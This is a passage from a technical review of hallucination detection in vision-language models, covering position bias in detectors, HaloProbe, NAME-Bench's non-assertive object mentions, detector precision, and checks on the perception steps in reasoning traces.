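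They tested this on 500 COCO photographs with LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, recording where in each response the hallucinated objects appeared. In one experiment they cropped the photographs to about a third of their area, which leaves fewer objects to describe. In another they put two sentences about the image into the prompt and asked the model for other details. Hallucinations appeared earlier in both cases, and they moved earlier still as the number of descriptive sentences in the prompt increased.

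If the prompt already mentions the woman, the bowl and the knife, the model has little left to describe except the window and the chair, so it gets to the invented dog sooner. The added sentences described real objects, so a build-up of false words can't explain the shift. Cropping is weaker evidence because it can also make the remaining objects harder to recognize.

Zheng and colleagues also gave each model five different prompts for the same image. Only about 30% of the hallucinated objects, counted by occurrence, appeared under just one prompt. The models therefore tend to hallucinate the same few objects for a given image rather than random ones. This consistency also limits methods such as semantic entropy, which look for disagreement between repeated answers.

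The order of description probably matters too. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that VLMs name large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and that small objects are harder to recognize. Both explanations make position a useful clue to hallucination in ordinary captions, but they give no reason to expect it to work when a model describes things in another order.

### Removing the earlier sentences

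A detector's scores may rise over the course of a caption because the detector responds to position or because later objects are more likely to be hallucinated. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the scores of SVAR, PAS, GLSim and Contextual Lens all had a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with position. In some captions, these detectors scored the second mention of an object as more likely to be hallucinated than the first, although the photograph was the same.

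To separate the two explanations, Chen, Yang and colleagues changed the text before an object and scored the object again:

1. **Remove** all the complete sentences before it. This moves the object to an earlier position but also takes away the information in those sentences.
2. **Replace** those sentences with others of similar length that fit any photograph, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This takes away the information but leaves the position almost unchanged.

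In the example caption, removing two sentences would move "dog" from word 21 to word 2. The test used only objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, so that there was enough text to remove.

The part of the drop in score due to position is the drop after removal minus the drop after replacement. If a score drops by 1.00 after removal and by 0.07 after replacement, position accounts for 93% of the drop. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position's share was about 20% for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. Internal Confidence didn't change, because the caption can't affect it.

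The result for PAS follows almost directly from its formula, which adds up attention to the earlier words of the caption. SVAR has the opposite problem, because a longer caption has more words to draw attention away from the image.

By contrast, NLL and entropy scores rose or stayed the same when the earlier text was removed, probably because a word is harder to predict without its context. Detector scores depended less on position in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4 than in the LLaVA models, but SVAR and PAS were still the most affected.

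### Replacing the photograph with a blank image

A detector that relies on the photograph should fail without it. Chen, Yang and colleagues kept each caption and its labels, replaced the photograph with a plain grey image and ran the detectors again. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, NLL, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, and GLSim and Contextual Lens fell to slightly above chance. SVAR and PAS performed almost as well as before, even though SVAR is supposed to measure attention to the image.

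The same happened on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP. On Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, however, SVAR got clearly worse without the photograph, as did PAS on InternVL2. A newer model doesn't guarantee a better result, since SVAR depended less on the image on Qwen3.5-9B than on the older Qwen3-VL-8B. A blank-image test on one VLM is therefore weak evidence of how the same detector behaves on another.

The grey image also helps to sort the hallucinations by cause. If the model still predicts "dog" at the same point in the caption when given the grey image, the word probably comes from the language prior. If the prediction changes, the photograph contributed to the error.

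On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the five detectors that use attention or hidden states beat NLL and entropy by at least 0.12 AUPRC at finding the first kind of error. They had no general advantage on errors that depended on the photograph, and NLL or entropy beat some of them by up to 0.11. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, NLL and entropy beat all five on these errors.

So access to a model's internals helps mainly when the text misled the model, and much less when the model misread the photograph. The group of errors classed as depending on the photograph is less reliable than the other, because a grey image is unusual input and may change some predictions for that reason alone.

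### Describing small objects first

Chen, Yang and colleagues then asked the VLMs to describe the smallest, least obvious or hardest-to-see things first and the prominent objects afterwards. This order could be useful in descriptions for people who can't see. It also makes hallucinations appear earlier, because the model starts with the objects it recognizes least well.

To keep the comparison fair, they scored only objects that appeared in both the new caption and the ordinary one. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell to near chance and scored below Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim. Position did no better than NLL and entropy. The drops were also large on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP but smaller on the three newer models.

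The ordinary test would not have revealed this weakness, however large the sample. Sampling the captions at random or asking for the most obvious objects first barely changed the results, because both keep the usual order. A developer who plans to use a detector with an unusual prompt needs to test it with that prompt.

### How pooling reverses the attention trend

SVAR rests on the finding by Jiang and colleagues that a model attends more to the image when it names a real object than when it names a hallucinated one. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) looked at the same layers of the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and compared objects at the same position in the caption. At most positions, the model attended to the image at least as much for hallucinated objects as for real ones.

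Both findings can be true. Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and hallucinated objects come later. These invented numbers show the effect:

| Part of the caption | Real objects | Average attention | Hallucinated objects | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 800 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.32 |
| Second half | 200 | 0.14 | 160 | 0.16 |
| Whole caption | 1,000 | 0.27 | 200 | 0.19 |

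Hallucinated objects have slightly higher attention than real ones in each half. But 80% of the real objects are in the first half, where attention is high, and 80% of the hallucinated ones are in the second, where it is low. Real objects therefore have higher average attention when the halves are combined. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

Repetition has a similar effect. Attention to the image is higher at an object's first mention than at later ones. Captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones, so the later mentions lower the average attention for real objects. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

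Total attention is thus a poor signal, but the individual attention heads still contain useful information. HaloProbe, the paper's proposed detector, takes 4,102 inputs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and nearly all of them measure how strongly and how evenly each of the model's 1,024 heads attends to the image. Replacing these attention inputs with random noise lowered HaloProbe's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.828.

### How HaloProbe separates position from other evidence

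Leaving position out would waste a useful clue. Including it in an ordinary classifier is also risky, because position is easy to learn and the classifier may then make little use of the attention heads. HaloProbe deals with this by training two models:

1. **The evidence model** receives all the inputs and outputs f, a probability that the object is real. Its training data contain equal numbers of real and hallucinated objects at each position and repetition count, so position alone can't predict the answer.
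2. **The prior model** receives only position and repetition count and outputs g, also a probability that the object is real. It trains on the data as they are, with many more real objects than hallucinated ones.

The final probability that the object is real combines the two:

p = f·g / [f·g + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

This follows from Bayes' rule. Because the first model's training data are balanced, f / (1 − f) estimates how much more likely the internal signals are for a real object than for a hallucinated one in the same position. The ratio g / (1 − g) gives the prior odds that the object is real, and multiplying the two ratios gives the final odds.

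Suppose f is 0.25 for the dog, which means odds of 1 to 3 that it is real. If 60% of objects at that point in a caption are real, the prior odds are 3 to 2. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 2, so p is 33% and the detector flags the dog. If the same signals had occurred near the start, where perhaps 90% of objects are real, the combined odds would be 3 to 1, so p would be 75% and the detector would miss the dog.

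HaloProbe therefore still uses position, but in a separate prior that a developer can inspect or replace. The prior is sensible for ordinary captions but would be misleading for captions that start with the smallest objects, unless someone retrained it on such captions.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe classified 90.0% of objects correctly, compared with about 84% for calling every object real. An ordinary classifier trained on the unbalanced data did nearly as well, with 89.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.922, against HaloProbe's 0.935. The separation made more difference in a test on unusual cases where position was misleading, with hallucinated objects from tokens 10 to 30 and real ones from tokens 110 to 130. There HaloProbe was right only 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing.

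Zohrabi and colleagues also used the detector to correct captions. They marked the flagged objects and had GPT-5 delete them with as few other changes as possible. The share of LLaVA-1.5 captions naming an absent object fell from 51.6% to 17.6%, and the object F1 stayed at about 75, so the method didn't remove objects at random. Without the separation into two models, the share was 28.8%. For Qwen3-VL, the full method reduced the share from 24.8% to 12.2%.

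### Signals that remain after position

If the detectors measured nothing but position, combining them would not help. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on position and then added the detectors in groups, starting with those most closely tied to position. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B:

| Inputs | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
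| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + NLL and entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS, two of the strongest detectors on their own, added almost nothing to the combination. NLL and entropy, the weakest, added 0.05 even after all the others had been included, because they detect different errors. Which detectors are worth combining varies between models. On Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, SVAR and PAS improved on position, while NLL and entropy helped less. The combined detector also needs labelled captions for training, which the separate methods largely do without.

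In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) extended the comparison to trained probes. They calculated the AUROC twice, first on all objects and then on a subset in which real and hallucinated objects had the same distribution of positions. One of their probes uses the caption's hidden states from the language model alone, without the image.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-7B, all | Same positions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all | Same positions |
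|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| PAS | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SVAR | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| GLSim | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Entropy | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Probe without the image | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

PAS drops to chance on both models once position no longer helps. The trained probes keep much more of their accuracy, especially on Qwen2.5-VL. But on that model, the probe without the image reaches 0.82, only 0.05 below the probe with the image. Most of what the probe with the image detects on Qwen2.5-VL could therefore come from the wording of the caption, a shortcut that controlling for position doesn't remove.

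### Objects that a caption names without asserting

Position affects a detector's score. The labels used to train and test detectors have a separate problem, because they usually treat every mention of an object as a claim that the object is there. The example caption mentions a cake without saying one is there, and counting that mention raises the hallucination rate from 20% (one of five asserted objects) to CHAIR's 33%.

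Hsu and colleagues built NAME-Bench to measure how common this mistake is. It has 25,497 object mentions from captions that five VLMs wrote for COCO photographs. GPT-4o read each caption without the image and decided whether it asserts that the object is present. COCO's labels then determined whether the object really is. The non-assertive mentions fall into four types:

- **Purpose**: the object is what something is for, as in "a bench for people to sit on".
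- **Depiction**: the object appears only in a picture, logo or text, as in "a poster of a horse".
- **Negation**: the caption says the object is absent, as in "no cars are visible".
- **Hedge**: the caption presents the object as uncertain, as in "possibly a remote control".

Two people checked 250 of the labels and agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 90.9% of them. The benchmark leaves out about 45% of the mentions that GPT-4o first labeled non-assertive, some because they were compounds such as "hot dog" and others because they fit none of the four types. The remaining cases are therefore clearer than those in ordinary captions.

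Newer models write more of these mentions and hallucinate less:

| Model | Non-assertive share of all mentions | Hallucinated share of asserted mentions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 4.4% | 5.7% |

CHAIR counted 46% to 54% of the non-assertive mentions as hallucinations, depending on the model. This hardly matters for LLaVA-1.5, where these mentions make up about 2% of the objects that CHAIR reports as hallucinated, but the share is 28% to 37% for the four newer models. A developer could therefore lower a newer model's CHAIR score by training it to write fewer hedges and negations, without making it any more accurate.

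THRONE does not solve the problem, although its language models read the whole description. It counted 48% to 55% of non-assertive mentions as hallucinations when its judges decided by majority vote instead of the usual unanimous vote. It handled negation much better than CHAIR but depictions worse. The judges must decide whether the text implies that an object exists, and a smaller language model can easily answer "yes" for a horse on a poster. Replacing the judges with Llama-3.1-8B lowered the share of non-assertive mentions counted as hallucinations from 51% to 41% on the four newer models.

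Detectors make the same mistake. Hsu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of the real, asserted objects. At that setting, the detectors flagged between 14% and 80% of the non-assertive mentions. These figures exclude HALP, which can't score individual mentions.

The types flagged most often depend on the method. On the four newer models, SVAR flagged 98% to 100% of negations but only 14% to 22% of depictions. A model has no car to attend to when it writes "no cars are visible", but it can attend to a horse on a poster. Trained probes had the most difficulty with hedges and depictions. Only NLL and entropy flagged less than 35% of every type.

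It is debatable whether a hedge is an assertion, since "possibly a bird" could mislead someone who can't see the picture. Hsu and colleagues therefore relabelled every hedge as an assertion and retrained the probes. On the newer models, the probes still flagged 29% to 58% of the other non-assertive mentions.

### What retraining can fix

One remedy is to train the probes on non-assertive mentions labeled as correct. The table gives results for the probe on a middle layer. "Natural share" means that non-assertive mentions are as common in the training data as in the model's captions, and "maximum" means that the training data has at least about half as many non-assertive examples as hallucinated ones. In each cell, the first figure is the share of non-assertive mentions that the probe flags, and the second is the share of hallucinations that it catches.

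| Model | None | Natural share | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52% / 49% | 23% / 50% | 2% / 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60% / 69% | 23% / 65% | 7% / 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51% / 64% | 23% / 61% | 7% / 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61% / 63% | 19% / 60% | 10% / 60% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 63% / 75% | 28% / 71% | 9% / 64% |

Retraining works well on LLaVA-1.5, where about 100 examples were enough to cut the rate to 4–6% for all five probes that score single mentions. The newer models needed five to ten times as many examples to reach 5–10%, and their probes then usually caught fewer hallucinations. The examples also have to cover each type. On LLaVA-1.5, leaving hedges out of the training data raised the share of hedges flagged from 3% to 19%.

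The captions seem to cause much of the difficulty. When the newer models processed LLaVA-1.5's captions instead of their own, about 100 examples reduced the rate to between 2% and 11%. In their own captions, the newer models appear to word hedges differently when the object is absent. The middle-layer probe flagged 73% to 83% of hedges about absent objects and 43% to 47% of hedges about objects that were present. On LLaVA-1.5, the two figures were 64% and 62%. The probe thus responds partly to whether the object is present, but it doesn't distinguish a cautious guess from a false statement.

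Hsu and colleagues added a text filter to the training-free detectors. The filter is a small classifier that uses the language model's hidden states for the caption, computed without the image, and mentions it labels non-assertive are never flagged. Without the filter, the detectors flagged 14% to 57% of non-assertive mentions. With it, they flagged 2% to 19%. The filter also discarded 2% to 4% of the real hallucinations on the newer models, compared with 0.2% on LLaVA-1.5.

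### How many flags are right

The falling hallucination rate creates a further problem for every detector, even one that uses the image properly. If a share r of the asserted objects is hallucinated, the precision of the flags is:

precision = r · recall / [r · recall + (1 − r) · false-positive rate]

The better probes catch about 60% of hallucinations and flag about 10% of real objects. The table applies a detector with this performance to 1,000 asserted objects from each model, using the rates from NAME-Bench.

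| Model | Hallucinated | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 282 | 169 | 72 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89 | 53 | 91 | 37% |
| InternVL3-8B | 70 | 42 | 93 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66 | 40 | 93 | 30% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 57 | 34 | 94 | 27% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and its AUROC could be the same throughout. But about seven in ten flags are correct for LLaVA-1.5 and only about three in ten for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because the newer model makes fewer mistakes. Deleting every flagged object from the newer model's captions would remove more than twice as many real objects as false ones.

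Non-assertive mentions lower precision further. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes about 53 of them for every 1,000 asserted objects. A probe that flags 60% of them adds 32 false alarms, and precision falls from 30% to 24%. Retraining can remove most of these extra alarms, but the 93 false alarms on real objects remain the larger problem. To get back to 70% precision on this model with the same recall, a detector would have to flag at most 1.8% of real objects instead of 10%.

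## Checking the perception steps of a reasoning trace, from 2025

Many newer VLMs write a reasoning trace before they answer. Unlike a caption, which mostly describes the image, a trace mixes description with inference. A perception step reports something seen in the image, such as "There is a chair to one side". A reasoning step draws a conclusion or adds general knowledge, such as "A dog is a living thing", which is true whatever the image shows. Later steps and the final answer build on earlier steps.

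Suppose someone shows two models the photograph of the woman and the tray and asks, "Is there any living thing in the picture?" The correct answer is yes.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | There is a chair to one side. (true) | A woman stands by the window. (true) |
| Perception | A dog sits under the chair. (false) | A bowl and a knife lie on the tray. (true) |
| Reasoning | A dog is a living thing. | Only animals and plants are living things, and a person is neither. |
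| Answer | Yes (correct) | No (wrong) |

Trace A hallucinates a dog and leaves out the woman, but its answer is still right because the woman is alive. Trace B describes the photograph correctly and then makes a bad inference. A test of final answers would rank A above B, and a hallucination detector would reverse that order. Whether a false step leads to a wrong answer also depends on the question. The same hallucinated dog would make the answer wrong if the question were whether there is a pet in the picture.

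Visual faithfulness is agreement between the perception steps and the image. It is separate from causal faithfulness, which concerns whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

### The Unfaithful Perception Rate

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, measure visual faithfulness with a judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and no reference labels:

1. The judge receives the image, the question and the trace, and first writes a short description of the image.
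2. It goes through the trace sentence by sentence and labels each one as perception or reasoning.
3. It labels each perception sentence as faithful or unfaithful to the image. Reasoning sentences get no second label.

The Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR) is calculated over a whole dataset:

UPR = unfaithful perception sentences / all perception sentences

Trace A has one unfaithful sentence out of two and trace B has none out of two, so their combined UPR is 1/4.

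Checking the perception steps is sentence-level hallucination detection applied to selected sentences. FaithScore, from 2023, already dropped analytical text and reported the share of the remaining sentences without a hallucination. The UPR is one minus that share, but it uses a stronger judge and doesn't split sentences into claims.

UPR therefore has the same weaknesses as other sentence scores, and adding safe observations lowers it without removing any errors. If trace A also mentioned the woman, the window and the tray in separate sentences, its UPR would fall from 1/2 to 1/5, even though the dog would still be in the trace.

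Labelling the steps is also difficult, because many of them are mixed. "The dog is waiting for food" contains both an observation and a guess, and if the judge labels it as reasoning, nobody checks the observation. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) allow a step to have several labels in *MM-THEBench*, a benchmark of 1,340 questions about images and videos. Recognizing the Eiffel Tower, for example, takes both perception and knowledge. Of the steps in their reference solutions, 50% involve perception, 60% reasoning and 15% knowledge. *ClinHallu* (2026) divides answers to medical questions into visual recognition, knowledge recall and the reasoning that combines them, and finds that the weakest stage varies between datasets.

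### How well the judge agrees with people

Uppaal and colleagues compared several judges with two human annotators on 300 traces from ThinkLite-VL, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The questions covered science, mathematics and university subjects. The table shows the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none.

| Judge | Perception steps | Unfaithful steps |
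|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The good judges agreed closely with people about how many steps report something visible, but only moderately about how many are false. For Claude 4 Sonnet, agreement about false steps ranged from 0.56 on science questions to 0.73 on mathematics. Describing the image first helped slightly. The overall figure fell to 0.66 without the description, and to 0.65 when the judge had to justify every label.

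These correlations compare counts per trace, not labels for individual sentences. If the annotators mark the dog as false and the judge marks the chair, both count one unfaithful step and agree perfectly. The traces averaged 5.7 steps, and the annotators marked an average of 0.6 as unfaithful, which means many traces had no error to locate. The check supports using the UPR to compare models, but it gives little evidence about whether the judge finds the right sentence. The annotators also wrote the paper, so they knew its definitions better than outsiders would.

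### Detectors on traces

A system that corrects a trace needs to find the sentence that needs correcting. Uppaal and colleagues tested five methods for this on traces by ThinkLite-VL. Three use the model's internal signals. SAPLMA trains a small classifier on hidden states, HaloScope learns from mostly unlabelled outputs, and the nearest-neighbour method compares a step with known examples. The other two prompt a model to judge the step, using either ThinkLite-VL itself or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reference labels come from Claude 4 Sonnet.

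| Detector | F1, faithful steps | F1, unfaithful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 67.5 | 8.9 |
| HaloScope | 91.5 | 14.9 |
| SAPLMA | 74.9 | 25.4 |
| ThinkLite-VL, prompted | 84.8 | 30.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.6 | 97.8 |

The scores for faithful steps are fairly high only because most steps are faithful. ThinkLite-VL had a UPR of 13.4% on the benchmark that supplied these questions. If the test data had the same rate, flagging every step would give an F1 of about 24 on unfaithful steps, close to SAPLMA's score and above those of HaloScope and the nearest-neighbour method.

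Probes did much better on objects in captions, but the comparison is unfair to them. On traces, they had only 500 questions for tuning, few of the steps were unfaithful, and a step can be wrong about a count or a position as well as an object. The training data also came mainly from the start of the traces, because long traces are rare. When Uppaal and colleagues trained a linear probe on the first two steps and tested it on later ones, its AUROC fell by about 10 points. They conclude that the way a model represents faithfulness changes during a trace. A probe trained on captions would face the same change and a different kind of text. The result shows that a simple probe trained on little data fails on traces, but the hidden states may still contain the information.

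Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-perfect F1 of 97.8 calls for even more caution. The detector and the model that supplied the reference labels belong to the same family, so they may miss the same details and use similar thresholds for calling a step unfaithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation with human counts was only 0.66. Correlation and F1 are on different scales, but the contrast suggests that the two Claude models agree with each other much better than either does with people. A fair test would need human labels for each step.

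### Rewriting the false steps

Uppaal and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to repair traces while the VLM was writing them:

1. The VLM writes a trace, and the detector looks for the first unfaithful perception step.
2. The VLM rewrites only that sentence, after a prompt that calls its description of the image incorrect. It has up to three attempts.
3. The VLM continues from the corrected sentence, and the detector checks the new text.

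Working from the first error onwards matters in a reasoning trace because, if the model hallucinates a dog, every later step may depend on it. In a caption, an editor could often delete the sentence that mentions the dog and leave the rest unchanged.

| Model | Benchmark | UPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4% → 1.7% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4% → 4.8% | 78.7% → 82.8% |
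| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0% → 7.9% | 55.3% → 64.3% |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9% → 3.1% | 30.7% → 37.3% |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2% → 1.4% | 41.3% → 41.7% |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8% → 2.3% | 50.7% → 47.7% |

The UPR fell in every case, but using one Claude model to choose the sentences to rewrite and another to score the result probably exaggerates the improvement. Accuracy, which doesn't depend on a judge, usually rose. ThinkLite-VL's gain of 4.7 points on MMVP amounts to only 14 of 300 questions. The gain of 9 points on the 1,000 questions from HallusionBench is stronger evidence.

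Reducing false steps did not always improve accuracy. OpenVLThinker's accuracy fell by 3 points while its UPR fell by four fifths. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's UPR on MMVP fell to 2.1%, almost as low as with Claude, but its accuracy also fell, to 32.0%. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps, its UPR was still 6.5%.

Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the detector's perception of the image rather than from better reasoning. If the question is whether there is a dog, a stronger model that rejects the sentence "There is a dog" has practically answered it. Having Claude answer the questions directly would be a useful comparison.

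The VLM also often failed to correct itself. Of 5,532 steps it had to rewrite, the detector accepted 38% after one attempt and 60% after three. For the other 40%, Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the VLM cannot recognize the detail in question, so asking again doesn't help.

### Scoring the objects in each step

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs*, use smaller tools instead of a large judge. Their scoring method, FaithEvi, checks the objects in each step:

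1. A language model lists the objects that the step claims are there.
2. A small classifier on top of CLIP, trained on POPE's data, estimates the probability p that each object is in the image.
3. Grounding DINO searches for the object and returns the confidence g of its best match.
4. The two combine into c = 0.7p + 0.3g. An object scores 0 if c is below 0.4, 1 if c is above 0.6, and c itself in between.

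A step's score is the average of its objects' scores, and the chain score is the average of the step scores. Suppose the dog has p = 0.30 and g = 0.10, which gives c = 0.24 and a score of 0. The chair has p = 0.90 and g = 0.80, which gives c = 0.87 and a score of 1. The step "A dog sits under the chair" then scores 0.5. The step "A woman in a red apron stands by the window" scores 1, because the woman, the apron and the window are all in the image. A trace with these two steps has a chain score of 0.75.

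Like CHAIR, FaithEvi therefore misses errors in colour, count and position. Half credit for the sentence about the dog is also generous, since the sentence as a whole is false. The object extraction is reliable, with 99.4% precision against the judgments of 25 annotators, but the step scores were not checked against human judgments on a large scale.

FaithAct, the accompanying method for writing traces, computes these scores during generation. When a step scores too low, the VLM rewrites it using the evidence from the tools. The table shows the chain score averaged over four benchmarks, and accuracy on RealWorldQA, a test with everyday scenes.

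| Model | Chain score, ordinary trace | Chain score, FaithAct | Accuracy, ordinary trace | Accuracy, FaithAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.2 | 58.9 | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 46.6 | 56.9 | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 45.7 | 51.7 | 68.1% | 67.8% |

FaithAct rewrites steps until they pass checks by the same tools that later score them, so the chain score should rise even if the traces are no truer. Accuracy is measured independently of these tools, and only Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by more than half a point. Its time per trace on RealWorldQA tripled, from 4.7 to 14.0 seconds.

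Absolute levels of faithfulness from different methods aren't comparable, and a chain score of 48 doesn't mean that half of the steps are false. In the experiments on rewriting, Claude 4 Sonnet labeled only 7% to 22% of the perception steps unfaithful for the four models, which were trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The benchmarks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from tools that give low scores to real objects.

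### Whether errors spread to the answer

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) tested whether false steps carry over into the answer. They asked R1-Onevision-7B, a reasoning model, to describe images in detail, and calculated CHAIR separately for the trace and the final description. The two rates had a correlation above 0.96. While writing the description, the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image, compared with the trace.

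They conclude that hallucinations start in the trace and spread to the answer. The evidence fits this explanation, but a photograph with hard-to-recognize objects would also cause errors in both places. A more direct test would be to remove the mention of the dog from a trace and have the model answer again.

Errors were also unevenly distributed within the traces. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 separate passages of free association, which they call divergent thinking, from ordinary ones, and three people checked the labels. The hallucination rate was about five times as high in the associative passages as in the ordinary ones. The labelling may have contributed to this difference, because a passage about things that aren't in the photograph is more likely to look like free association.

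To find such passages automatically, they decode each of the m image patches with the logit lens. If pᵢ(y) is the probability of token y at patch i, the visual entropy of the token is:

E(y) = −(1 / log m) · Σᵢ pᵢ(y) · log pᵢ(y)

Visual entropy was higher in associative passages. Lowering the probability of tokens with high visual entropy in those passages reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object by 30%. This method adapts a detector from captioning research to reasoning traces, but Ma and colleagues tested how well it identifies association rather than false steps.

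Errors don't always spread, because a model can correct itself later in the trace. It may write "A dog sits under the chair" and then "No, that is only a shadow". In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared small open models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions from the same families. Self-correction appeared in 21% to 55% of the reasoning models' responses and in 3% to 15% of the ordinary models' responses.

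They also measured how often a model reached the right answer despite at least one failure in its trace, such as a visual hallucination, a skipped step or an invalid inference. On visual puzzles, the reasoning models did so in 23.0% of cases and the ordinary ones in 8.4%. The rates were nearly equal on mathematics with images (45.9% against 47.5%) and on university-level questions (32.9% against 33.8%). The UPR does not account for such recoveries, so it counts the dog as an error even if the model retracts it in the next sentence.

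*MM-THEBench* measures how often reasoning traces contain hallucinations, including traces that reach a correct answer. Huang and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Fewer than 15% of the traces with a correct answer contained a hallucination, compared with more than 30% of those with a wrong answer. Traces with only perception errors were less strongly associated with wrong answers than traces with reasoning errors.

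Differences between the benchmarks explain much of the apparent conflict between this finding and the gains in accuracy from rewriting false perception steps. Questions in MMVP and HallusionBench focus on details that a model is likely to get wrong, while *MM-THEBench* includes mathematics, charts and screenshots, where many visible details don't matter to the answer. Uppaal and colleagues also instructed the detector they used for rewriting to ignore errors irrelevant to the question.

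The judge in *MM-THEBench*, Qwen3-32B, is not given the image. It compares each trace with a list of the steps that a correct solution needs, so it can miss an invented object, such as a dog, that no listed step covers. The researchers also could not see the traces of GPT-5, o3 and the Gemini models, so they asked these models to explain their steps in the visible answer. These explanations may be tidier than the original traces.

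### Whether longer reasoning weakens perception

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. All the reasoning models did worse than the originals on five perception benchmarks, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. On four of these benchmarks, scores dropped less for models trained by reinforcement learning alone than for models first trained to imitate written reasoning.

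Reasoning training and longer traces usually go together, so Liu and colleagues also varied the length for a given model. One method steers the hidden states. They averaged the hidden states over long traces and over short ones, and added a multiple of the difference to every layer while the model was writing:

h′ = h + α · (h_long − h_short)

A positive α lengthens the trace and a negative one shortens it. Accuracy generally rose with length at first and then fell. Accuracy on perception questions was highest with short or moderate traces, while mathematical questions benefited from longer ones. Leaving the trace empty lowered accuracy on both. Longer reasoning thus harmed perception only beyond a certain point, a more limited finding than the title suggests.

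The RH-AUC score summarizes the trade-off between perception and reasoning as reasoning length varies. It is the area under a curve that plots accuracy on perception questions against accuracy on reasoning questions at each length, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A high value means that a model maintains its perception accuracy as its reasoning improves. The model with the highest perception accuracy doesn't necessarily have the highest RH-AUC. ThinkLite-VL-7B had the highest accuracy on perception questions (63.3%) but an RH-AUC of 0.52, while Ocean-R1-7B had 62.3% and 0.63.

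The proposed cause of the errors in traces is that reasoning models pay less attention to the image, and less still as the trace grows. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also reports this decline over the steps of a trace. But attention to the image falls in any long text, and in captions its link with hallucination largely disappeared once researchers compared objects mentioned at the same position in the caption. The decline may contribute to the errors in traces, but nobody has yet made the same comparison for them.

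All the models in the 2025 study came from one family, and their training differed in many ways besides trace length. The scores also measure answers rather than perception steps. More recent results suggest a smaller effect. For five models in *MM-THEBench*, including Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between trace length and the rate of perception errors was between 0.05 and 0.12, so length would explain at most about 1.5% of the variation. The correlation with reasoning errors was between 0.05 and 0.23. Harder questions lead to both longer traces and more errors, so even these weak correlations may overstate the effect of length.

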